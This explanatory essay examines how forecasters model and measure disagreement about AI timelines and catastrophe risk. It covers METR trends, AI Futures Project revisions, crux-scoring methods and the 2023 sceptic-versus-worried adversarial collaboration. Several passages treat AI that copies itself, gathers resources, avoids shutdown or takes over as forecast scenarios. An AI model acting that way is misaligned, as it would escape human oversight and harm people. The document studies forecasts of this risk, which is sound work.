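The shape of the curve made a difference of five years, as much as all the changes between the two models combined. But a somewhat shorter doubling time removed most of the delay. METR can measure the doubling time, so disagreements about it are easier to settle than disagreements about whether a time horizon could ever be infinite. Kokotajlo warned that assuming exponential growth might require changing the other values too, because someone who believes in exponential growth probably means something different by a time horizon and might require a different one for an automated coder.

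At the time of the test, nobody knew which doubling time to use. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kokotajlo suspected that the recent speed came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning training that companies couldn't sustain, and he expected the trend to slow down in the next year or two.

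In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years of work to one. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), these and a few smaller changes moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

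By then the measurements were also getting less precise. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report that Davidson and Epoch AI used, now works at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 could complete about half of tasks that take people 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. AI could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and the human completion times for the longest ones were often guessed rather than measured.

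METR has since made harder tasks. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). On the new tasks, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate.

The AI Futures Model uses an 80% success rate, at which time horizons are roughly a quarter as long, or about seven hours. With plain exponential growth at METR's pace, these horizons would reach a year of work in spring 2029 and ten years of work in spring 2030. A sceptic can therefore reject the disputed accelerating curve and still get dates only a year or two later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028. To get a much later date, she would have to argue that the trend will slow down or that long time horizons on METR's tasks don't mean that AI can do a programmer's job.

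### Two ways around the curve

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that people strongly disagreed about the curve's shape and that this could lead to vastly different predictions. They hadn't persuaded people about the curve, so they added two alternatives to METR's trend that depended on it less for estimating when coding will be automated. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, and the other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

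The authors prefer coding uplift, and a simplified version of that method needs only three numbers. Subtracting 1 from the uplift leaves the extra speed that AI provides, which the method assumes will keep doubling at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(extra speed needed ÷ extra speed now).

Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

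| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Coding fully automated |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An automated coder requires a 32-fold speed-up | September 2028 |
| The extra speed doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| AI makes programmers 4 times as fast today | September 2027 |
| AI makes programmers only 4% faster today | spring 2030 |

The threshold for an automated coder hardly matters here, although it had been one of the most obscure parts of the time-horizon method. Today's speed-up from AI matters most, and estimates of it differ widely. The 4% is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound and comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of 4% to 20%. METR thought those results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The fourfold figure is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff, and the authors think staff probably exaggerate.

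This bypasses the dispute about the curve without resolving it, but I would rather have the new disagreement than the old one.

Researchers can time programmers working with and without AI, but no experiment today can show how AI will progress once it is doing tasks that take people decades.

Kokotajlo got almost the same date for automated coding from three methods, based on METR's trend, coding uplift and revenue. He said he had guessed the values before seeing the results, and he took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because one person chose all the values and the methods share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power.

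The AI Futures Project acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote, where the authors say they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing values. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland looked at the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift values. A year earlier, in the discussion of titotal's critique, he told a reader that he had probably tuned the original model towards his beliefs to some extent, although he had tried not to.

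### Who changed their mind?

The authors changed their median forecasts several times. The medians below are for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Those up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which the group wrote after newspapers misreported its forecasts.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
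|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland attributed the July 2025 change in his forecast partly to corrections to the model, so criticism changed his beliefs as well as his code. Kokotajlo reported his new date in August after a conversation with Greenblatt. In December he wrote that the new model clashed with his intuition that automated coding was less than five years away, and that he was mostly going with the model. That counts against the suspicion that modellers only confirm what they already believe, especially since the later dates made *AI 2027* look less prescient.

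Kokotajlo's move to a 2028 median was not a response to critics. According to the group's own record, he made it in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's second method had convinced him. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a blog post that praised titotal's work, instead attributes the move to events after publication.

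No outside critic, including titotal, appears to have changed position in the published exchanges. titotal said he would wait for a full description of the revised model before judging it, and meanwhile raised further objections to the curve. One AI safety researcher called the December reply impressive but thought it missed the main problem. He thought it more than 50% likely that superintelligence would need at least one further breakthrough, which could take a very long time to arrive. The model would need a new step to account for this, so correcting its existing steps can't answer his objection.

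Other sceptics accept the trends but doubt what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the start-up Mechanize, who disagree more about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI than about how fast the scores will rise. That disagreement could remain even if METR's latest figures are exactly right.

Sharing a model didn't bring even its two main authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, closer to agreement. In August 2026 a reader pointed out that their medians were no closer together than before. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo said it was increasingly causing him angst. Because they use the same equations, they can compare every setting and see where they differ, but many settings are judgements that can't be checked against available data.

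New evidence brought them closer three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They all now thought that AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed its development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

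The forecast has therefore returned to roughly the year that titotal criticized, and for a more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. New evidence about AI progress has outweighed the delay from correcting the original model's errors. This doesn't vindicate that model, because its early dates depended partly on a bug and on ignoring diminishing returns. Critics will find the new forecast harder to check, because METR's estimate depends partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, whereas titotal could find the bug in the original model's public code.

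## How can a shared model show what two people disagree about?

Comparing two people's settings is harder in a model like Kokotajlo and Lifland's than in one that only multiplies probabilities, like the toy model of catastrophe. Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic both accept the toy model's three steps and enter these numbers:

| | Worried expert | Sceptic | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
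| Someone builds such systems | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0% |
| One goes astray | 50% | 10% | 5 | 41% |
| People fail to stop it | 50% | 5% | 10 | 59% |
| **Catastrophe** | **20%** | **0.4%** | **50** | **100%** |

The easiest check is to swap one number at a time. If the sceptic uses the expert's 50% probability that a system goes astray, her total rises from 0.4% to 2%. If she instead uses his 50% probability that people fail to stop it, her total rises to 4%. They give the same probability that someone will build such systems, so swapping that number changes nothing.

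Percentage points are a poor way to divide up the gap, though. If the sceptic changes "goes astray" and then "fail to stop", the first change adds 1.6 points and the second adds 18. In the opposite order, "goes astray" adds 16 points.

Ratios avoid this problem because adopting the expert's number for "goes astray" always multiplies the total by 5, and adopting his number for "fail to stop" always multiplies it by 10. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so log 50 = log 5 + log 10. Each step's share is its own logarithm divided by log 50, which is 41% for "goes astray" and 59% for "fail to stop".

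The same method works on the reviews of Carlsmith's argument. Lifland's total was about 74 times Garfinkel's. Their disagreement about alignment accounts for 37% of that gap, about disempowerment for 23%, about whether people can build the systems for 18%, and about major damage for 14%. The other two premises account for the remaining 8%.

Each premise's share of the gap becomes confusing when two people disagree in opposite directions on different premises. Carlsmith's total was 2.3 times the anonymous engineer's, but his number for major damage was 6.5 times as high. That one premise accounts for more than 200% of the gap, because the engineer gave higher numbers than Carlsmith for three others. For a pair like this, listing the ratios is clearer.

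### When the order matters

The method fails in models where one setting changes how much another matters. In the simpler timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a forecaster who thinks a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of six weeks, and expects each doubling of the horizon to take 10% less time than the last, gets a forecast of 29 months. Another forecaster, who thinks it needs ten years and expects every doubling to take the same time, gets 73 months, a difference of 44 months.

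If the first forecaster switches to steady doublings and then raises the requirement, the switch adds 16 months and the higher requirement adds 28. In the opposite order, the higher requirement adds only 8 months and the switch adds 36, because the later doublings on the accelerating curve are so quick that a higher requirement adds little time. Taking logarithms doesn't remove this dependence on order, because the ratios also depend on it.

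Models in which AI speeds up AI research have the same difficulty, because the effect of better algorithms depends on how much research AI already does. One solution is to average each setting's effect over every possible order of changing the settings, which economists call the Shapley value. Here the average is 26 months for the curve and 18 for the requirement. This splits the gap fairly, but neither forecaster would see exactly those changes on the screen. Ten disputed settings have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a computer would normally use a random sample of them.

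### Three things people call a crux

People who disagree about a model's output may still agree on the input that affects it most. In Davidson's model, the training requirement has the largest effect on the length of takeoff. If two people both accept his figure of 10³⁶ FLOP but expect takeoffs of different lengths, they must disagree about something else.

People can also disagree widely about an input that hardly affects their forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which ended with the two sides still far apart. The researchers asked participants how likely various events were by 2030, and how each event would change their forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years). The table gives the median answers to three of these questions.

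| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried, sceptics | Worried forecast if it happens, if not | Sceptics' forecast if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Researchers find a convincing theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |

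The two groups disagreed more about whether testing would be required than about any other event, but their median forecasts of catastrophe would be the same whether or not it was. They agreed about the chance that alignment would be solved, and only the worried group would change its forecast if that happened.

The evaluators' conclusion is a testable crux, because people will know it by 2030 and it would change at least some forecasts on both sides. Whether people could stop a runaway AI may be the largest disagreement in the toy model, but nobody can observe the answer this year, so the sceptic and the expert would need to find something observable that bears on it.

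Turning a broad disagreement into a testable question can also go wrong. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this, the median participant in each group expected to learn nothing. One participant had already reviewed a paper claiming such a result, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

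### How much would an answer teach one person?

The value of information (VOI) is how much learning the answer to a question would change one person's forecast, in expectation. If U is the catastrophe and *c* is the event in the question, Rosenberg and colleagues define it as

VOI = P(*c*) × KL(P(U | *c*) ‖ P(U)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(U | not *c*) ‖ P(U)).

P(U | *c*) is the conditional probability of the catastrophe if the event happens. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

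KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)).

Value of information (VOI) is based on scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who believes *p* but forecasts *q* should expect to lose KL(*p* ‖ *q*) points, so VOI is the improvement in score a person expects from knowing the answer. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

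In one of their examples, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and gives the event a 20% chance. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms,

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.013.

More than four-fifths of the question's value comes from the less likely answer. The value is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compare it with the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most she could learn. That maximum is 0.244, and this question provides about 5% of it.

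In a matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and also gives an event a 20% chance. Her forecast would rise to 3.4% or fall to 0.4%, depending on whether it happens. These changes are small in percentage points, but the question provides about 9.5% of the most she could learn, because she started with much less uncertainty.

A question's value of information (VOI) is zero when its answer wouldn't change the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance to a set of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks, but her forecast of catastrophe was 3% whether they happened or not.

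### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded in a known direction

In the worried participant's example, the event would lower her forecast by 18.8 points, and its absence would raise it by 4.7. Weighted by their chances, the fall and the rise are both worth 3.76 points, so they cancel. They have to cancel, because a consistent forecast is already an average of the forecasts she might hold later:

P(U) = P(*c*) × P(U | *c*) + P(not *c*) × P(U | not *c*).

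She can think a rise is much more likely than a fall, as she does here, but she can't expect her forecast to be higher on average once she knows the answer. If she did, she should raise it now. The researchers used this rule to ask fewer questions, since participants had to give only three of the probabilities and the fourth followed from the formula: (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) ÷ 0.8 = 0.297.

Under the rule, the sceptic in the toy model, at 0.4%, can give at most a 2% chance of ever agreeing with the expert's 20%, because any higher chance would imply that her forecast should already be above 0.4%. The expert can consistently give up to an 80% chance of his forecast falling to 0.4%, if he expects to become almost certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases.

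A sceptic who says she probably won't change her mind much is therefore not necessarily being stubborn. If she says there is a good chance she will come round to 20% within a few years, her current estimate of 0.4% is too low. The same reasoning explains why sceptics' raw VOI scores, before any comparison with the maximum, are so small.

The rule doesn't restrict what people expect of each other, so the worried expert may think that alarming evidence is likely and will surprise the sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated this by combining the probabilities the worried group gave each event with the sceptics' own conditional forecasts. The evaluators' question then rose from eighth to second among the questions most informative to sceptics. The researchers suggest that people could bet on such differences.

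### Would an answer bring two people closer?

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much learning the answer would narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts, in expectation. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, the researchers measure the gap as

D = KL(*a* ‖ *b*) + KL(*b* ‖ *a*).

VOD is today's gap minus the average gap after the answer:

VOD = D − [*w* × D(if *c*) + (1 − *w*) × D(if not *c*)].

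The weight *w* combines the two people's probabilities for the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If VOD is positive, the question is a convergent crux, and the pair should disagree less once they know the answer; if VOD is negative, it is a divergent crux, and they should disagree more.

In an invented example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. Bob gives both a 1% chance. If AGI arrives, they will both put the risk at 60%, and the gap disappears. If it doesn't, Alice will still say 60% and Bob will say 0.4%, so the gap grows from 1.28 to about 1.53. Their combined chance for AGI is 50%, so the expected reduction in the gap (VOD) is 1.28 − 0.5 × 1.53, or about 0.5. Learning whether AGI arrives should therefore remove about 40% of their disagreement.

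A question can be convergent without both people moving towards each other. In the real data, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a worried participant, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities in the table above, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought this second result was more likely, so the gap would shrink by about one percentage point on average.

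The researchers' main example of a divergent crux is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will say by 2030 that they have halved their estimates of the risk. Riley, who was worried, gave this a 20% chance, and would lower a forecast of 30% to 15% if it happened or raise it to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose forecast was almost zero, gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't change her forecast either way.

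By Riley's numbers, the average gap would stay at 30 points. It widens to about 33 only because VOD combines Riley's 20% with Claire's 1%, giving the reassuring news a chance of about 5%. So a negative VOD doesn't always mean new information will push people apart. For this pair, it mostly reflects their disagreement about how likely the news is.

Moving a slider for regulation in a causal model shows the effect of regulation with everything else held fixed, while a conditional forecast can also reflect what the forecaster infers from the regulation having passed. If she learns that governments have passed strict rules, she may conclude that AI has become alarming and raise her forecast of the risk, even if she thinks the rules help. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants made this kind of inference. The forecasts therefore show what participants would treat as evidence about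 the risk, but can't show which policies they think would reduce it.

### Asking experts for better questions

These measures are only useful if someone thinks of good questions to score. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot, usually one for each of three dates.

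The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the result. Eight forecasters, all superforecasters or people with similar records, spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shorter list. The team compared their ratings with those for popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

In the final comparison, nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten existing questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the existing ones. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

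| Question | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.7% |
| Best existing question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.3% |

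The comparison favours the new method because most of the interview questions had passed a first round of screening for how informative they were, while the team chose the existing questions for their popularity. People also write questions for forecasting sites because the events interest them, not because those events might predict extinction.

One person can also sway an average over eight. One forecaster's rating for the question about voting and money was 25% of the maximum, because that event would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 10%. Three others wouldn't have changed their forecasts. The results are encouraging for the interviews, but they don't reliably rank the warning signs.

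The team also asked 11 worried experts to rate some of the questions. One asks whether, by 2070, there will still be no AI system that is both generally capable and well aligned. On average, a yes would move the two groups' forecasts of extinction in opposite directions, multiplying the experts' by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. For the experts, this was the most informative question they rated, scoring nearly 15% of the maximum.

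Scores for separate questions can't simply be added, because one event may make another more likely or less informative. The team therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, and seven of them responded. Their average forecast would be 10.7 times as high if all four alarming events happened, and would fall to about a third of its current level if none did. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations, too many to ask about, so anyone who wants to include more events needs a model of how they are connected.

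### Which disagreements fit on a slider?

All these methods assume people can express their disagreement as probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, offers some evidence on how often they can. The September 2026 version covers episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to 2026. The researchers used language models to extract the guests' conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. They paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including arguments by guests who had never met, and looked for incompatible premises.

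They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the pair settled another one. This version divides factual premises into current facts and forecasts, and calls moral premises evaluative. The shares below are for 7,477 pairs of arguments about existential risk.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Where it fits in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | Equations and switches, though a parameter can set the strength of a link |
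| Forecast | 26% | Parameters |
| Current or past fact | 19% | Parameters, if the fact is a quantity |
| Moral | 11% | Occasionally a parameter |
| Definitional | 4% | Users have to agree on it first |

Sliders work best for forecasts and facts, which make up 45% of the total. Another 40% is causal, so a page with only sliders would miss much of the disagreement even if people chose their numbers carefully.

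The researchers compare the AI scientist Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. A model could represent that disagreement with a parameter for the speed of progress. The two also disagree about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, but none of Carlsmith's six sliders separately represents these defensive systems, an omission the PIBBSS fellows complained about.

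Debates about AI companions are harder to put into a model because about a third of the disagreements were moral, such as whether comfort from an AI can be as valuable as comfort from a person. The sample was small, though, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the share was this high only because guests talked about values more often. In debates about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were forecasts.

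The percentages are rough because language models classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they worked from summaries that language models had written, and they didn't check how the models classified disagreements. Guests also left about 40% of their definitional and moral premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, the small share of disagreements about values fits the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which opponents had weeks to question each other directly.

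When a model has a slider for a moral question, a disagreement about that question can look like a factual one. Swapping Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' answers on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe changes the total by a factor of 2.4, and a disagreement of the same size about hacking would change it by the same amount. Evidence about AI could settle the dispute about hacking, but it might not settle the moral one.

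## Did sceptics and worried experts converge when they answered the same conditional questions?

The two groups hardly converged. Over the eight weeks of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several people who changed their forecasts gave reasons that had little to do with their opponents' arguments.

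The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were hearing the arguments about AI for the first time, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to change their minds. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

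### Eleven against eleven

The 2023 project was better set up for debate than the tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% and stood out for explaining their reasoning well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to give a risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first candidates, and a broader search followed.

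The work ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best ones into 33 questions that participants spent up to ten minutes on, and four that they spent about an hour on.

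The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's definition, which would probably also include a permanent AI takeover that left a few billion people alive and reasonably prosperous.

The narrow definition explains some of the gap between the groups, but not most of it. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics evidently thought this much more likely than extinction, but their median forecast was still only 1%, compared with 32% for the worried group.

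### Who moved, and why

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Nearly all the movement in percentage points came from the worried experts. Proportionally, the sceptics' median rose by a fifth and the worried experts' median fell by a fifth, so the worried median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times. The two groups' final estimates almost overlapped, with the highest sceptic estimate at 2% and the lowest worried estimate at 2.4%.

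Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. One of the three halved a 60% forecast, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the definition of catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

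It's hard to separate the effects of the news and the debate, though. A participant who went from 21% to 18% said the main cause was thinking harder about regulation, which their original forecast had mostly left out. Sceptics kept stressing that society would react to danger, so the debate may have prompted that thought. The organisers had no comparison group of people who followed the news that spring without debating anyone, so nobody can say how much of the five-point fall the debate caused.

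The format also favoured the case for worry. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Even so, the median sceptic's estimate moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

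### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of convergence: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

They found little evidence that the two groups had failed to engage with each other. At the end of the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Both groups wrote that the case for low risk rests on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how little of the theory has evidence behind it. They also agreed that the case for high risk rests on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and companies' incentives to be careless. Seven sceptics and six worried participants said they were satisfied with the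 other group. Three worried participants were dissatisfied, and some people on both sides thought their opponents had misunderstood them.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' lists leave out an argument worried participants had made, that humanity's *survival* needs many things to go right. A participant called Teshi explained that sceptics think extinction requires events A, B, C and D, so they multiply four probabilities and get a low number. Teshi and many others in the worried group think survival requires X, Y and Z, so they multiply three probabilities and get a low chance of surviving.

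This is the same structural disagreement as the one between the toy model's three steps to catastrophe and its critic's three safeguards, and users can't express it by moving the sliders. At least one sceptic had heard the argument, because his opponent made it to him on a call. But if most sceptics considered it a minor point, they understood the other side's premises better than how the other side combined them. That is a reason to think Rosenberg and colleagues were a little too confident in ruling out misunderstanding.

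### Would news before 2030 settle it?

The two groups did not give similar forecasts of catastrophe even when they assumed the same events, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The question that would bring opponents closest together was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, Blake and Yael, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.48.

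Pairs varied widely around that median. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, this question, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, was the best one for reducing their disagreement. It would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a worried participant at 30%. Other pairs would end up further apart, partly because the worried participants disagreed with each other about what a positive result would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others thought it would show that the evaluators were doing their jobs and had caught the problem in time.

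The groups also wanted to know about different events. The table shows the median value of information for several events by 2030, as a share of the maximum a participant could learn.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
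| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A sceptic called Gus said that if the alignment researchers didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later, and it would depend on their reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were assuming that if people with good judgement had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened to justify it, and were not planning to copy their peers.

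It is sensible for a superforecaster to worry more about AI risk if other superforecasters do, but this makes a poor crux. Her answer shows whose judgement she trusts without identifying an event that would make her or the others more worried.

Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either group: whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would write successful apps and academic reviews, and whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI. The organisers didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so the small effects of single questions can't show how far a run of bad or good news would narrow the gap between the groups.

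### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three sceptics said it would never happen.

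The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and AI might run out of useful training data. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that someone would build such AI by 2100 without it coming into wide use, compared with 4% for the median worried participant. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument similarly gave high probabilities to people building dangerous systems and low ones to what came next.

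Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Over the thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from a career-advice organisation, led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on this timescale.

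The organisers got closer numbers by asking a broader question about a longer period, without anyone having to change their mind. The groups were still thinking of different disasters. For the period before 2100, the worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse, compared with the worried group's 2%. Extinction made up almost none of the sceptics' 7.6% for this century.

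The groups also differed sharply on whether world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. The worried group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every worried participant. The 22 participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Those who thought it less likely reasoned that output could grow that fast only if AI was under control.

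This limits how much the growth models can help settle the argument about catastrophe. If GATE predicted 15% growth using settings everyone accepted, and everyone believed the prediction, six of the 11 sceptics would be no more worried, according to their own conditional forecasts.

### What counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues attributed many of these disagreements to different starting assumptions about how fast the world changes. The sceptics assumed that big changes usually take a long time, which makes extinction within 77 years unlikely. The worried group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was the claim that a species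 which had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would soon disappear. For the worried group, it was the claim that people could live safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

The two groups also disagreed about how far to trust theory. Blake, a sceptic, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the worried group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps than the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations.

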